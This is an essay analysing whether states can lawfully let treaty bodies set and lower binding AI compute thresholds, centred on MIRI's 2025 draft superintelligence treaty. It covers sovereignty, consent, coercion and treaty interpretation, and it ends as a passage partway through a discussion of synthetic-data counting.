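# Treaty Bodies That Set Binding AI Limits: Delegation, Sovereignty and Constitutional Law

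## What an AI treaty would delegate

International delegation occurs when states authorize an international body to make decisions or take actions that affect them. Several draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) would delegate the power to set, and later change, binding limits on how companies develop AI, a power that governments normally keep for themselves. A typical limit caps the computation a developer may use to train a model. Under these drafts, a treaty body (an organ set up by the treaty) could lower the cap years after a state had joined, and the state would have to enforce the new cap. Whether a government can validly promise to do so depends partly on state sovereignty (a state's legal independence and its authority over its own territory and people) and partly on what its constitution lets it promise by treaty.

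In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that researches the risks of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty (the "MIRI draft") has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues call its numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. No government has adopted the draft, but it is specific enough to test against the law.

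*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides AI agreements into rules, institutions that enforce the rules and resolve disputes, and technical means of checking compliance. States delegate authority to the institutions. If an institution may also rewrite the rules, that authority includes rulemaking.

### How states make and change a treaty

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Diplomats can take years to negotiate the text. More than ten years passed between the first United Nations discussions on supervising nuclear material and the finished statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (Baker 2024, *International law and advanced AI*).

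Governments then sign the treaty, but signing usually does not yet oblige a state to carry it out. It gives the government time to get whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. The state then ratifies, formally telling the other parties that it consents to be bound. A state that did not sign can accede later, with the same effect. The treaty enters into force once a stated number of states have ratified. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets that number at two, with a wait of sixty days after the second ratification.

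The treaty would bind states directly and companies only through them. As Baker explains, each state would have to pass domestic law imposing the limits on its own AI companies. A treaty could place duties on companies directly, but international law seldom does this, and states would still do most of the enforcing.

Changing a treaty normally means repeating the process that created it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an amendment by default binds only the parties that accept it, and the old text still binds the others. States can agree on a different rule. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, give the example of the United Nations Charter, where an amendment binds every member once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. At the International Monetary Fund, some amendments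 take effect despite objections if members with 85 percent of the votes are in favour. Many treaties also put technical detail in annexes, which a treaty body can revise by a simpler procedure, and the MIRI draft would extend that kind of procedure to its central numerical limit.

### What the thresholds measure

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a limit stated as the number of FLOP used to train a model.

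The count is the number of chips times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run. Sixteen H100s (a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia) cost about $500,000 in 2025. At low numerical precision and half their peak rate, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. By Scher and colleagues' figures, such a cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

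Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP of a planned run in advance, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Larger runs also need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count and trace.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after t years a training run of T operations yields what once took T × 3^t, so a threshold of T would have to fall to T / 3^t to hold capability constant. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and 10^22 after a little more than four.

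Scher and colleagues set the limit for the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP because they expect AI trained below that level with 2025 methods not to be dangerous, and because it leaves some buffer against better methods. The limit was slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If methods kept improving on trend, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP from August 2025, so the unchanged limit would allow a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

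Progress also comes in jumps. One invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factof about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods to slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues expect some to continue anyway. A yearly review could come months after a jump. The draft allows quicker changes to its limits, which Scher and colleagues justify by saying that AI in general changes fast.

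An evaluation threshold is a limit stated as a result on tests of what an AI model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. It tracks the danger more directly, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, describes several problems with it. Small changes in a test's wording can change the score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every harmful ability. The review also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, since answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. Because a test needs a model to work on, an evaluation threshold can halt a training run partway or block a release but cannot stop a run from starting.

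An evaluation threshold gives a treaty body more discretion than a compute threshold if the body has to choose the tests, run them and judge the results. A FLOP total leaves little to dispute once the parties have agreed how to count, but proposals differ on the counting method. The MIRI draft counts operations in a 16-bit number format or in the format actually used, whichever total is higher, while Miotti specified 32-bit operations. Experts also disagree on the level. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals in which control begins anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

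### Thresholds in existing law

No treaty in force gives an international body the power to set compute or evaluation thresholds for AI. Existing binding thresholds come from legislation, and they trigger duties rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Binding duties to evaluate models are rarer still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

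The EU is close to an exception, because its member states created it by treaty and, as Scholefield and colleagues note, the AI Act leaves revision of the threshold to the EU's AI Office. But the threshold comes from a law that its institutions passed under the general legislative powers member states had given the EU, not under a treaty about AI limits.

The only treaty specifically about AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Its entry into force would not create a body of the kind MIRI proposes. The convention commits states to protect human rights,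 democracy and the rule of law when they and their companies use AI, but sets no compute or evaluation threshold. Its parties meet to discuss the convention and make recommendations, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

### Articles II to IV of the MIRI draft

Article II contains the definitions and sets three compute thresholds. The Strict Threshold is 10^24 FLOP. The Strict Post-training Threshold is 10^23 FLOP and applies to further training of a finished model, including any model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues added it because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the released models, but governments can stop large modifications to them. The Monitored Threshold is 10^22 FLOP, which is low enough to catch medium-sized projects but too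 high for hobbyists to cross by accident.

Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits in Article IV without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows parties to respond to such attempts with "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the hardware, normally after milder measures such as sanctions. So a treaty body that lowers a threshold also widens the range of conduct for which a country could, as a last resort, be attacked.

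Article III creates two organs, the Coalition Technical Body and the Executive Council. The Technical Body is a staff of experts under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can recall at any time. The Council's first members are the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the Technical Body.

Thresholds can change by two routes. In the ordinary route, the Director-General proposes a change and either Council member can block it. The text is unclear about what happens if the Council stays silent. Article III lets the Technical Body "propose" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Article XIV lets the Technical Body "change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that changes take effect if the Council does nothing.

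The second route is for emergencies. If inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and here too each member has a veto.

Suppose a French laboratory is halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. On 1 March the Director-General learns of a new training method that makes runs of that size far more powerful, and lowers the Strict Threshold to 3 × 10^23. France must prohibit the run from that day, because Article IV has no exemption for work in progress. The limit returns to 10^24 unless the United States and China both approve the new figure by 31 March, but France has no vote at any point.

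Three gaps in this procedure would matter to a lawyer:

- The general veto over the Technical Body suggests that Washington or Beijing could cancel the change on day two, but the words "remain in effect for thirty days" point the other way.
- No clause stops the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day thirty-one.
- The text does not confine the power to tightening, although it is hard to imagine a security risk that calls for a looser limit.

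Article IV requires each party to refrain from runs above the two strict thresholds and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from carrying them out. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the party must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The run may start only after on-site inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the Technical Body can order a pause. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, subject to the Council's veto.

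### Other drafts

Miotti's 2023 treaty banned systems above the same figure, 10^24 FLOP, and required states to regulate those above 10^21. The parties were to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. They also promised to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The treaty left the agency's creation, and any voting rule, to a later agreement.

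The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would rely on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and could add other measures. Development above the threshold would remain legal under audit, but would have to pause if the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk. The paper's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations make the states responsible for carrying out the pause. The proposal doesn't specify how institutes from rival countries would settle a disagreement, which is a serious omission in a treaty that, by the paper's own account, needs both the United States and China.

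A treaty text related to the MIRI draft shows how much voting rules matter. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and thirty-day power. But its Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by majority, so eight states could make an emergency limit permanent over American and Chinese objections.

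### Delegating and promising

Bradley and Kelley distinguish commitments, in which states promise to behave in a certain way, from delegations, in which states give a body authority to make decisions or take actions. Article IV of the MIRI draft contains both. The ban on runs above 10^24 is a commitment, however strict, because a parliament knows the limit when it votes. The next line is a delegation because it lets the Technical Body change that limit. Miotti's clause on a future agency is only a commitment, since a promise to negotiate does not yet give anyone authority.

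Their broad definition of delegation includes bodies that can only give advice, whereas the legal scholar Edward Swaine, whom they cite, reserves the term for authority that has some legal effect. Their definition also applies when a state sits on the body that makes the decisions. They distinguish eight types of authority, and the MIRI draft uses all of them.

| Type of authority | Power in the MIRI draft | Who would hold it |
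|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Amend any article, with effect for all parties and without their ratification | Executive Council |
| Regulatory | Change thresholds and technical definitions; maintain the whitelist | Technical Body and Director-General, subject to veto |
| Adjudicative | Determine that a party has violated the agreement | Executive Council |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Inspect sites, approve or refuse runs above 10^22 FLOP, order pauses | Technical Body; American and Chinese inspectors |
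| Agenda-setting | Propose technical changes; choose which amendments go forward | Director-General; Executive Council |
| Research and advice | Test models to learn whether the thresholds need revision | Technical Body |
| Policy implementation | Run the budget and coordinate the tracking of chips | Executive Council; Technical Body |
| Redelegation | Pass specific Council powers to the Technical Body | Executive Council |

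Two of these powers are hard to classify. Bradley and Kelley treat changes to a treaty's annexes as regulatory and changes to the treaty itself as legislative. In the MIRI draft, the thresholds are in Article II, in the body of the agreement, so changing one looks like an amendment. Scher and colleagues put them there to make the text concrete, and they acknowledge that a real treaty might keep such details elsewhere. Moving the thresholds to an annex would not change a laboratory's obligations, but it could matter a good deal in a country whose constitution requires fresh approval for new treaty commitments.

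The exceptions for runs above 10^24 are also hard to classify. Bradley and Kelley class the Security Council's power to authorise the use of force as legislative because it makes lawful what the Charter otherwise forbids. An exception to the AI ban does the same on a smaller scale, though it resembles routine licensing.

According to Bradley and Kelley, the size of a delegation depends on its legal effect and on the body's independence. Legal effect is greatest when decisions bind states and are backed by strong sanctions. Both would be true of a changed threshold under the MIRI draft. A body is more independent when its mandate is vague, supervision is light, it can act without a state's consent, it does not depend on that state for money, and leaving is difficult. The draft's emergency mandate is vague, since "security risk" is about as elastic as "threat to the peace", which Bradley and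 Kelley cite to explain why the Security Council's powers are so extensive. Leaving is also difficult, because a state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

The answer on the remaining features differs from state to state. The United States and China fund the Technical Body, can dismiss its head and can block any lasting change. For them the delegation is short-term, although for up to thirty days they might have to obey a limit that neither had approved. Every other party is permanently subject to a supranational body, meaning one whose decisions can bind a state that did not agree to them.

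The United States and China would still be delegating authority even though each has a veto. Bradley and Kelley argue that even the permanent members of the Security Council delegate, because they need the Council's approval for some uses of force. The United States would be in a similar position under the MIRI draft. It could stop the treaty's own Council from making a stricter limit permanent, but if China objected, it could not raise the limit of 10^24 or license one of its own companies to exceed it.

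## Sovereignty and consent to future obligations

A government that needs Beijing's agreement before one of its own companies may train a large model has lost some freedom. Whether it has lost sovereignty depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least four things:

- legal independence, meaning that no other state has legal authority over this one
- exclusive authority at home, meaning that no outsider takes part in governing the territory
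- self-government, meaning that the people have the final say over their laws
- practical freedom of action, meaning a country's real ability to get what it wants

Lawyers usually mean legal independence together with authority over territory and people. Politicians often move between all four in a single speech.

### Which of these a threshold affects

The political scientist Stephen Krasner also distinguished four meanings in a 1999 book, though not quite the same four. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent state. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace settlement of 1648, is the exclusion of outsiders from a country's structures of authority. Domestic sovereignty concerns how a country organises public authority and how well that authority works. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border.

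Krasner stressed that a country can have one kind of sovereignty without another. Taiwan runs its own affairs, but few states recognise it. The MIRI draft has to account for Taiwan's status because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement that already covers nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

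None of Krasner's categories is about the people ruling themselves. Sarooshi (2004), in *The Essentially Contested Nature of the Concept of Sovereignty*, calls the scheme useful but adds other contrasts, including one between the sovereignty of a government and that of its people. Sarooshi treats sovereignty as an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for an idea whose users will always disagree about what it requires. On this view, arguments about sovereignty keep returning to which powers belong to government, who should exercise them, and how. States argue about this at home, and Sarooshi concludes that they can do so just as legitimately inside an international organisation, because no national definition takes priority.

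That may explain why the debate continues, but it would not help a judge decide whether an order from the Director-General binds France. In disputes between states, judges have generally taken sovereignty to mean independence.

When the Director-General stops the French laboratory's run on 1 March, the threshold affects each of the four senses of sovereignty differently. France would keep its legal independence, since it would still be a recognised state that could sign other treaties and eventually leave this one. Its exclusive authority at home would shrink the most, because a foreign official would have set a limit that French police must enforce, and American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether a French company could start even a much smaller run. The effect on self-government depends on how France joined and how easily its voters could reverse the decision. Its practical freedom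 could grow or shrink. France would lose the option of building a very large model, but so would everyone else, and a government that fears superintelligence might consider itself better off.

### The consent argument

Defenders of delegation have a short argument that none of this infringes a state's sovereignty:

1. Making a treaty is a way of using sovereignty, not of giving it up.
2. A state that accepts a procedure for making decisions accepts the decisions that come out of it.
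3. Decisions taken under the procedure therefore rest on the state's own consent.

The usual authority for the claim about treaty-making is the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In March 1921 the British steamship *Wimbledon* arrived at the Kiel Canal in northern Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia had been at war and Germany was neutral, so the director of canal traffic turned the ship away. Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it, which included Britain. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany.

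Germany argued that a state's right to act as a neutral in wartime is an essential part of its sovereignty, and that a state could not renounce this right in advance. The Court rejected this argument and ruled against Germany. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by making such a promise, and that the "right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

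The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), a paper in the yearbook of the International Law Commission, repeats this rule and contrasts it with the position of protected states, which have placed themselves under a stronger power and usually cannot make treaties of their own. A state that cannot make binding promises thus appears to lack full sovereignty. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a paper on the case, describes the Court as circumventing the underlying tension between sovereignty and binding rules rather than resolving it.

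Wehberg (1959), in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, recalls that the French jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty in 1577 as the highest authority over citizens and subjects, independent of the state's laws. If a sovereign stands above all law, it is hard to see how its promises could bind it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the British Parliament as an example. A parliament that is completely free at every moment can never bind itself, because it can repeal any law it enacts. If its power includes the power to limit itself, it can bind itself, but it is less free afterwards. Hart thought that logic could not decide between these two kinds of supreme power, and that one has to look at the rules the legal system actually follows.

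Hart applied the same reasoning to states. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway, 2008) quotes his statement that a state's sovereignty "is that area of conduct in which it is autonomous". International law determines the size of that area and plainly lets states reduce it by treaty. Hart also argued that consent can't be the source of all international obligations, because a promise creates an obligation only if there is already a rule that promises bind, and no state can create that rule by promising. Consent can still explain why a treaty's threshold applies to France and not to a country that stayed out.

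Under the rule of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), a state can free itself from a treaty or change its terms only with the other parties' consent, according to Cheng's *General Principles of Law as Applied by International Courts and Tribunals* (1987).

*Wimbledon* does not prove that a state which accepts a procedure also accepts its results. The Court spoke of a state that promises "to perform or refrain from performing a particular act". Germany had made that kind of promise, since Article 380 specified which canal it had to open and to whom, and nobody could later add a second canal to the obligation.

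The judges in *Wimbledon* also accepted that a clause restricting a state's sovereign rights should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, though not against its plain terms. The MIRI draft's emergency clause is unclear about whether the Director-General can renew an order after thirty days, and a court that followed *Wimbledon* would have some reason to rule out renewal.

The German judge, Schücking (1923), went further in *Opinion dissidente de M. Schücking*, arguing that countries with a right of passage must respect the vital interests of the state that granted it. Munitions trains had already caused riots in several German towns, and no ship could get through the canal's locks without German workers. He thought Germany was only relying on a limit that every such grant contains. A government facing a ruinous new threshold would probably make the same argument, and under *Wimbledon*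 it would probably lose unless the treaty contained an exception.

### Consenting to what nobody can foresee

Accepting the results of a procedure in advance is a familiar idea in private contracts. Two companies can agree that an independent valuer will set the price of a building. Neither can reject the price just because it hoped for a better one, but either can object if the valuer prices the wrong building.

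Critics of delegation think that treaty bodies get much more latitude than a valuer. They compare joining one to signing a blank cheque, and argue that a state has not really agreed to obligations if it does not know what they will be. Hathaway, an American legal scholar, answers a group of these critics known as the New Sovereigntists, who include John Yoo, Jack Goldsmith and Curtis Bradley (of Bradley and Kelley). In Hathaway's account, they all worry that international law takes authority from a country's own lawmakers and gives it to foreign states and distant organisations.

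Hathaway's main reply is that these critics overlook consent. A treaty body has authority over a state only because that state's own institutions granted it, so delegation is one way those institutions exercise their power. Hathaway relies even more on the fact that most states can take the authority back. On this view, a state that obeys a body only while it chooses to remain a member is not meaningfully under outside control. This reply is weaker for the MIRI draft, because leaving is slow and burdensome.

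Hathaway also argues that critics consider only what states give up. A government may be able to achieve some goals, such as preserving fish stocks or lowering trade barriers, only if other governments accept the same restrictions. Hathaway compares accepting such restrictions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. This reasoning applies well to AI limits, since a country that stopped training large models would gain little if its rivals carried on.

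Hathaway answers the blank-cheque objection by arguing that governments often want decisions whose content they can't predict. They may delegate because a specialised body works faster, because it can take the blame for unpopular choices, or because they want to bind their successors. They intend somebody else to make the later decisions, even though they don't intend each one.

That seems right for decisions of the expected kind, but Hathaway concedes that it does not cover cases where a body makes a decision its members once considered unimaginable or claims a power they never gave it. Hathaway's main example is the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law prevails over national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, although the founding treaty contained neither principle. The political scientists Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell say that the court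 did this despite the declared opposition of member governments. Andrew Moravcsik instead sees European integration as a series of rational choices by national leaders. If Stone Sweet and Brunell are right, membership alone does not show that the states had consented to those rulings.

A state joining the MIRI draft could easily foresee that the thresholds it must later observe would be lower. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a body that wanted to hold AI ability constant would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to roughly 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP over ten years. A single H100 chip could perform that many operations in less than five hours.

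A parliament that thought it was voting for controls on giant data centres could end up with controls on single chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Yet the draft sets no lower limit on thresholds. Requiring fresh ratification for any threshold below, say, 10^22 FLOP would make the original consent much more meaningful.

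A state can estimate where a numerical threshold will be in five years, but it can't estimate which research will be restricted by then. Article VIII of the draft lets a division of the Technical Body classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited, and lets it change both the categories and the definition of restricted research. Parties may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each party sends a representative to the division, but the article does not give those representatives a vote. Restricted research must "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. This test limits the division's discretion somewhat, but experts could disagree about whether almost any new idea in machine learning meets it.

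A decision that a state could not have foreseen when it joined would still bind it if the treaty gave the Technical Body the power to make that decision and the body followed the procedure. Cheng writes that a treaty in force "must be observed as it stands", and an adjustable treaty includes its adjustment procedure. The blank-cheque objection is better understood as a reason to draft the power narrowly, or not to join, than as a ground for treating the decision as invalid.

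### Binding later governments

The government that joins an AI treaty may be out of office long before the treaty body makes its most important decisions. International law treats the state as the same party through elections, revolutions and new constitutions, and in general its treaty obligations end only if the state itself is absorbed or breaks up.

Treaties did not always bind a state's later governments as firmly as they do now. Hathaway explains that early treaties were often private agreements between princes, which a new ruler was much freer to ignore. The modern rule makes long-term cooperation possible. Two states that have agreed on a border can move their soldiers elsewhere and build roads near it, but only if each expects the other's next government to respect the border.

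However, the next government may represent very different people. By Hathaway's count, the 187 states with constitutions had adopted 261 entirely new ones since 1960, and since 1945, 49 countries had become considerably more democratic within a short time. If a dictator committed a country to a treaty body, the elected government that followed would have to keep the dictator's promise and obey the body's new decisions. The comparison with Ulysses, who restrained only himself, is therefore weaker here.

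Governments can also use treaties against their opponents at home. Hathaway cites James Vreeland's finding that governments are more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund when more domestic actors can block their policies, because they can use the Fund's conditions to force through changes that would otherwise fail. This is part of a wider democratic objection to delegation, but it also shows that a state's consent can reflect the wishes of only one faction within it.

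The objection is too broad if it makes every long-lived commitment illegitimate, since constitutions and public debts also bind people who never voted for them. A later government also inherits the treaty's benefits, in this case other countries' restraint. Hathaway's answer is to keep delegations revocable, though a state that revokes one may face consequences.

A government that cannot leave might argue that circumstances have changed. Wehberg reports that most writers allow a state to demand revision of a treaty on that ground, but not to end or change it on its own. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal for a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms the obligations they have left to perform. Cheaper training methods would almost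 certainly fail this test, because they are foreseen in the MIRI draft. A new government's different views on AI would be even less likely to pass.

### Joining under pressure

Consent means little if a state had no real choice. The judges enforced the Treaty of Versailles even though Germany had signed it after the Allies threatened to resume the war. Schücking's dissent notes that the Allies had also refused a German proposal to make the canal clauses more precise.

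Under the Vienna Convention, two kinds of coercion now invalidate a state's consent to a treaty. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the diplomat or president who gave it. The standard example is the Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha, whom Hitler and Göring bullied through the night in March 1939 until he signed away the country's independence. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side procured it by threatening or using force against the other state in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

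Article 52 does not mention economic pressure. At the conference that adopted the convention, nineteen states proposed adding it. They withdrew the proposal after others objected, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion.

The MIRI draft relies heavily on economic pressure. Article VI creates a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement. It also bars sales of other advanced chips to those states without the Technical Body's authorisation. Advanced chips are those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which would include the processors in modern phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues say members could cut off this access too. They also mention economic sanctions for reluctant states.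 A country that refused to join could hardly build its own supply, because the Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

None of this would void a state's consent under Article 52. It is harder to say whether the consent would be morally free. Hathaway draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick and later writers, who call a proposal coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be. In 1854 Commodore Matthew Perry returned to Tokyo Bay with eight American ships and obtained a treaty opening Japanese ports. This was coercion because Japan had a right to be free from attack. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement only because an earlier deal between Canada and the United States threatened its exports. Hathaway replies that, even if this is true, Mexico had no right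 to stop its neighbours from making a deal.

States have no general right to buy from one another, which suggests that a country that cannot buy chips is more like Mexico than Japan. But most states belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid export bans, with an exception for security. Members of an AI treaty would rely on that exception. They would have a serious argument for AI chips, since unmonitored chips could defeat the whole agreement, but a weaker one for the chips in phones. Hathaway also acknowledges that coordinated sanctions "can carry force just as surely as does a gun", so non-military threats can also make consent doubtful.

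The draft's Protective Actions, which can include military strikes, come closer to breaching Article 52. Scher and colleagues write that the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" is a positive incentive to join. A country with large data centres might therefore sign partly to avoid becoming a target.

A country outside the treaty would not breach it by training a large model, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The UN Charter permits force against such a country only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. If members threatened unlawful strikes and the country signed because of the threat, its consent would be void, and so would its acceptance of any later threshold. A clause allowing strikes only with the Security Council's authority would largely remove this problem, but it would give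 Russia, Britain and France a veto over enforcement.

### Sovereignty as good standing

Some scholars reject the assumption that obligations to treaty bodies reduce sovereignty. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that hardly any state can now achieve security or prosperity alone. In their view, sovereignty now largely consists in being a member, in reasonably good standing, of the network of treaties and organisations that regulate trade, security, money and the environment. They used this to explain why states usually keep their promises even when nobody punishes them for breaking one. A state with a reputation for defiance risks losing its place in the network and much of its influence.

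Hathaway quotes a similar claim by the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who measures sovereignty by a country's influence in the world and its ability to make its people safer and better off. By that measure, Beck says, countries that share sovereignty end up with more of it. France would then become more sovereign by accepting an AI threshold, because it would gain some protection from superintelligence that it could not provide for itself.

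The obvious objection is that this changes the meaning of "sovereignty." Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, and nobody thought it less sovereign than Austria, which had joined in 1955. Chayes and Chayes explain well why states accept limits, but they mostly describe practical freedom of action. A critic who complains that a foreign official can now make rules for French laboratories is talking about exclusive authority at home. France's gain in influence may make the loss of that authority worthwhile, but it does not answer the complaint. The same objection will apply to any theory that defines sovereignty by which methods of settling disputes a state accepts.

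The redefinition also makes the problem of pressure worse. If sovereignty means good standing, a coalition that shuts a country out of the chip trade until it joins is taking away some of its sovereignty, and the country's consent looks less free than it did under the older definition. Good standing also doesn't capture differences in power between members. The United States and France could both be in good standing under the MIRI draft, but only the United States could veto a permanent change to the threshold.

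## Interpreting an obligation and creating a new one

When a treaty body lowers a threshold, every government can see that its obligation has changed. An obligation can also grow while the threshold stays the same, if someone decides that the words around it cover more than a state had assumed. A state that joins a treaty consents to what the words mean, including meanings that only become clear later, but not to additions, unless the treaty gives somebody the power to make them. The consent argument therefore depends on being able to tell an interpretation from an addition.

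### A ruling about counting

Suppose another French laboratory wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The run therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). This is 10% below the Strict Threshold of 10^24, so American and Chinese inspectors may approve it.

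The laboratory generated 4 trillion of the tokens itself, using a larger model with 50 billion parameters. This is common practice, and developers call the resulting text synthetic data. Generating each token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the model's parameters aren't adjusted afterwards, so the total is 2 × 5 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the Technical Body rules that these operations count as training, the total rises to 1.3 × 10^24 and France must stop the run, even though the threshold is still 10^24. Lowering the threshold to 8.9 × 10^23 would also stop the run, but it would affect every developer, while the ruling affects only those who use synthetic data.

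Calling a change a "clarification" also affects the procedure it must follow. An emergency cut in the numerical limit lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the Director-General's emergency power does not extend to the definition of a training run. A clarification of that definition would take effect without a proposal to the Council and would not lapse, although either Council member could presumably veto it. A Technical Body that wanted to act quickly would therefore have a strong reason to call a new rule a clarification, and the commentary by Scher and colleagues lists "clarifying limits" among the body's functions.

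### The rules in Articles 31 and 32

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention tells an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and any annexes. The interpreter must also take account of three things outside the text:

- any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means
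- any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement
- any relevant rules of international law that apply between them

Article 32 adds supplementary means of interpretation, such as the drafting history. An interpreter may always use these to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result.

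The wording of the MIRI draft supports the laboratory's position. Article II defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and generating text does not in itself optimise any model's parameters. The larger model's parameters stay fixed while it generates the text, and the smaller model may not exist yet. However, the definition expressly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and is adjusted accordingly, so some text generation is already part of a training run.

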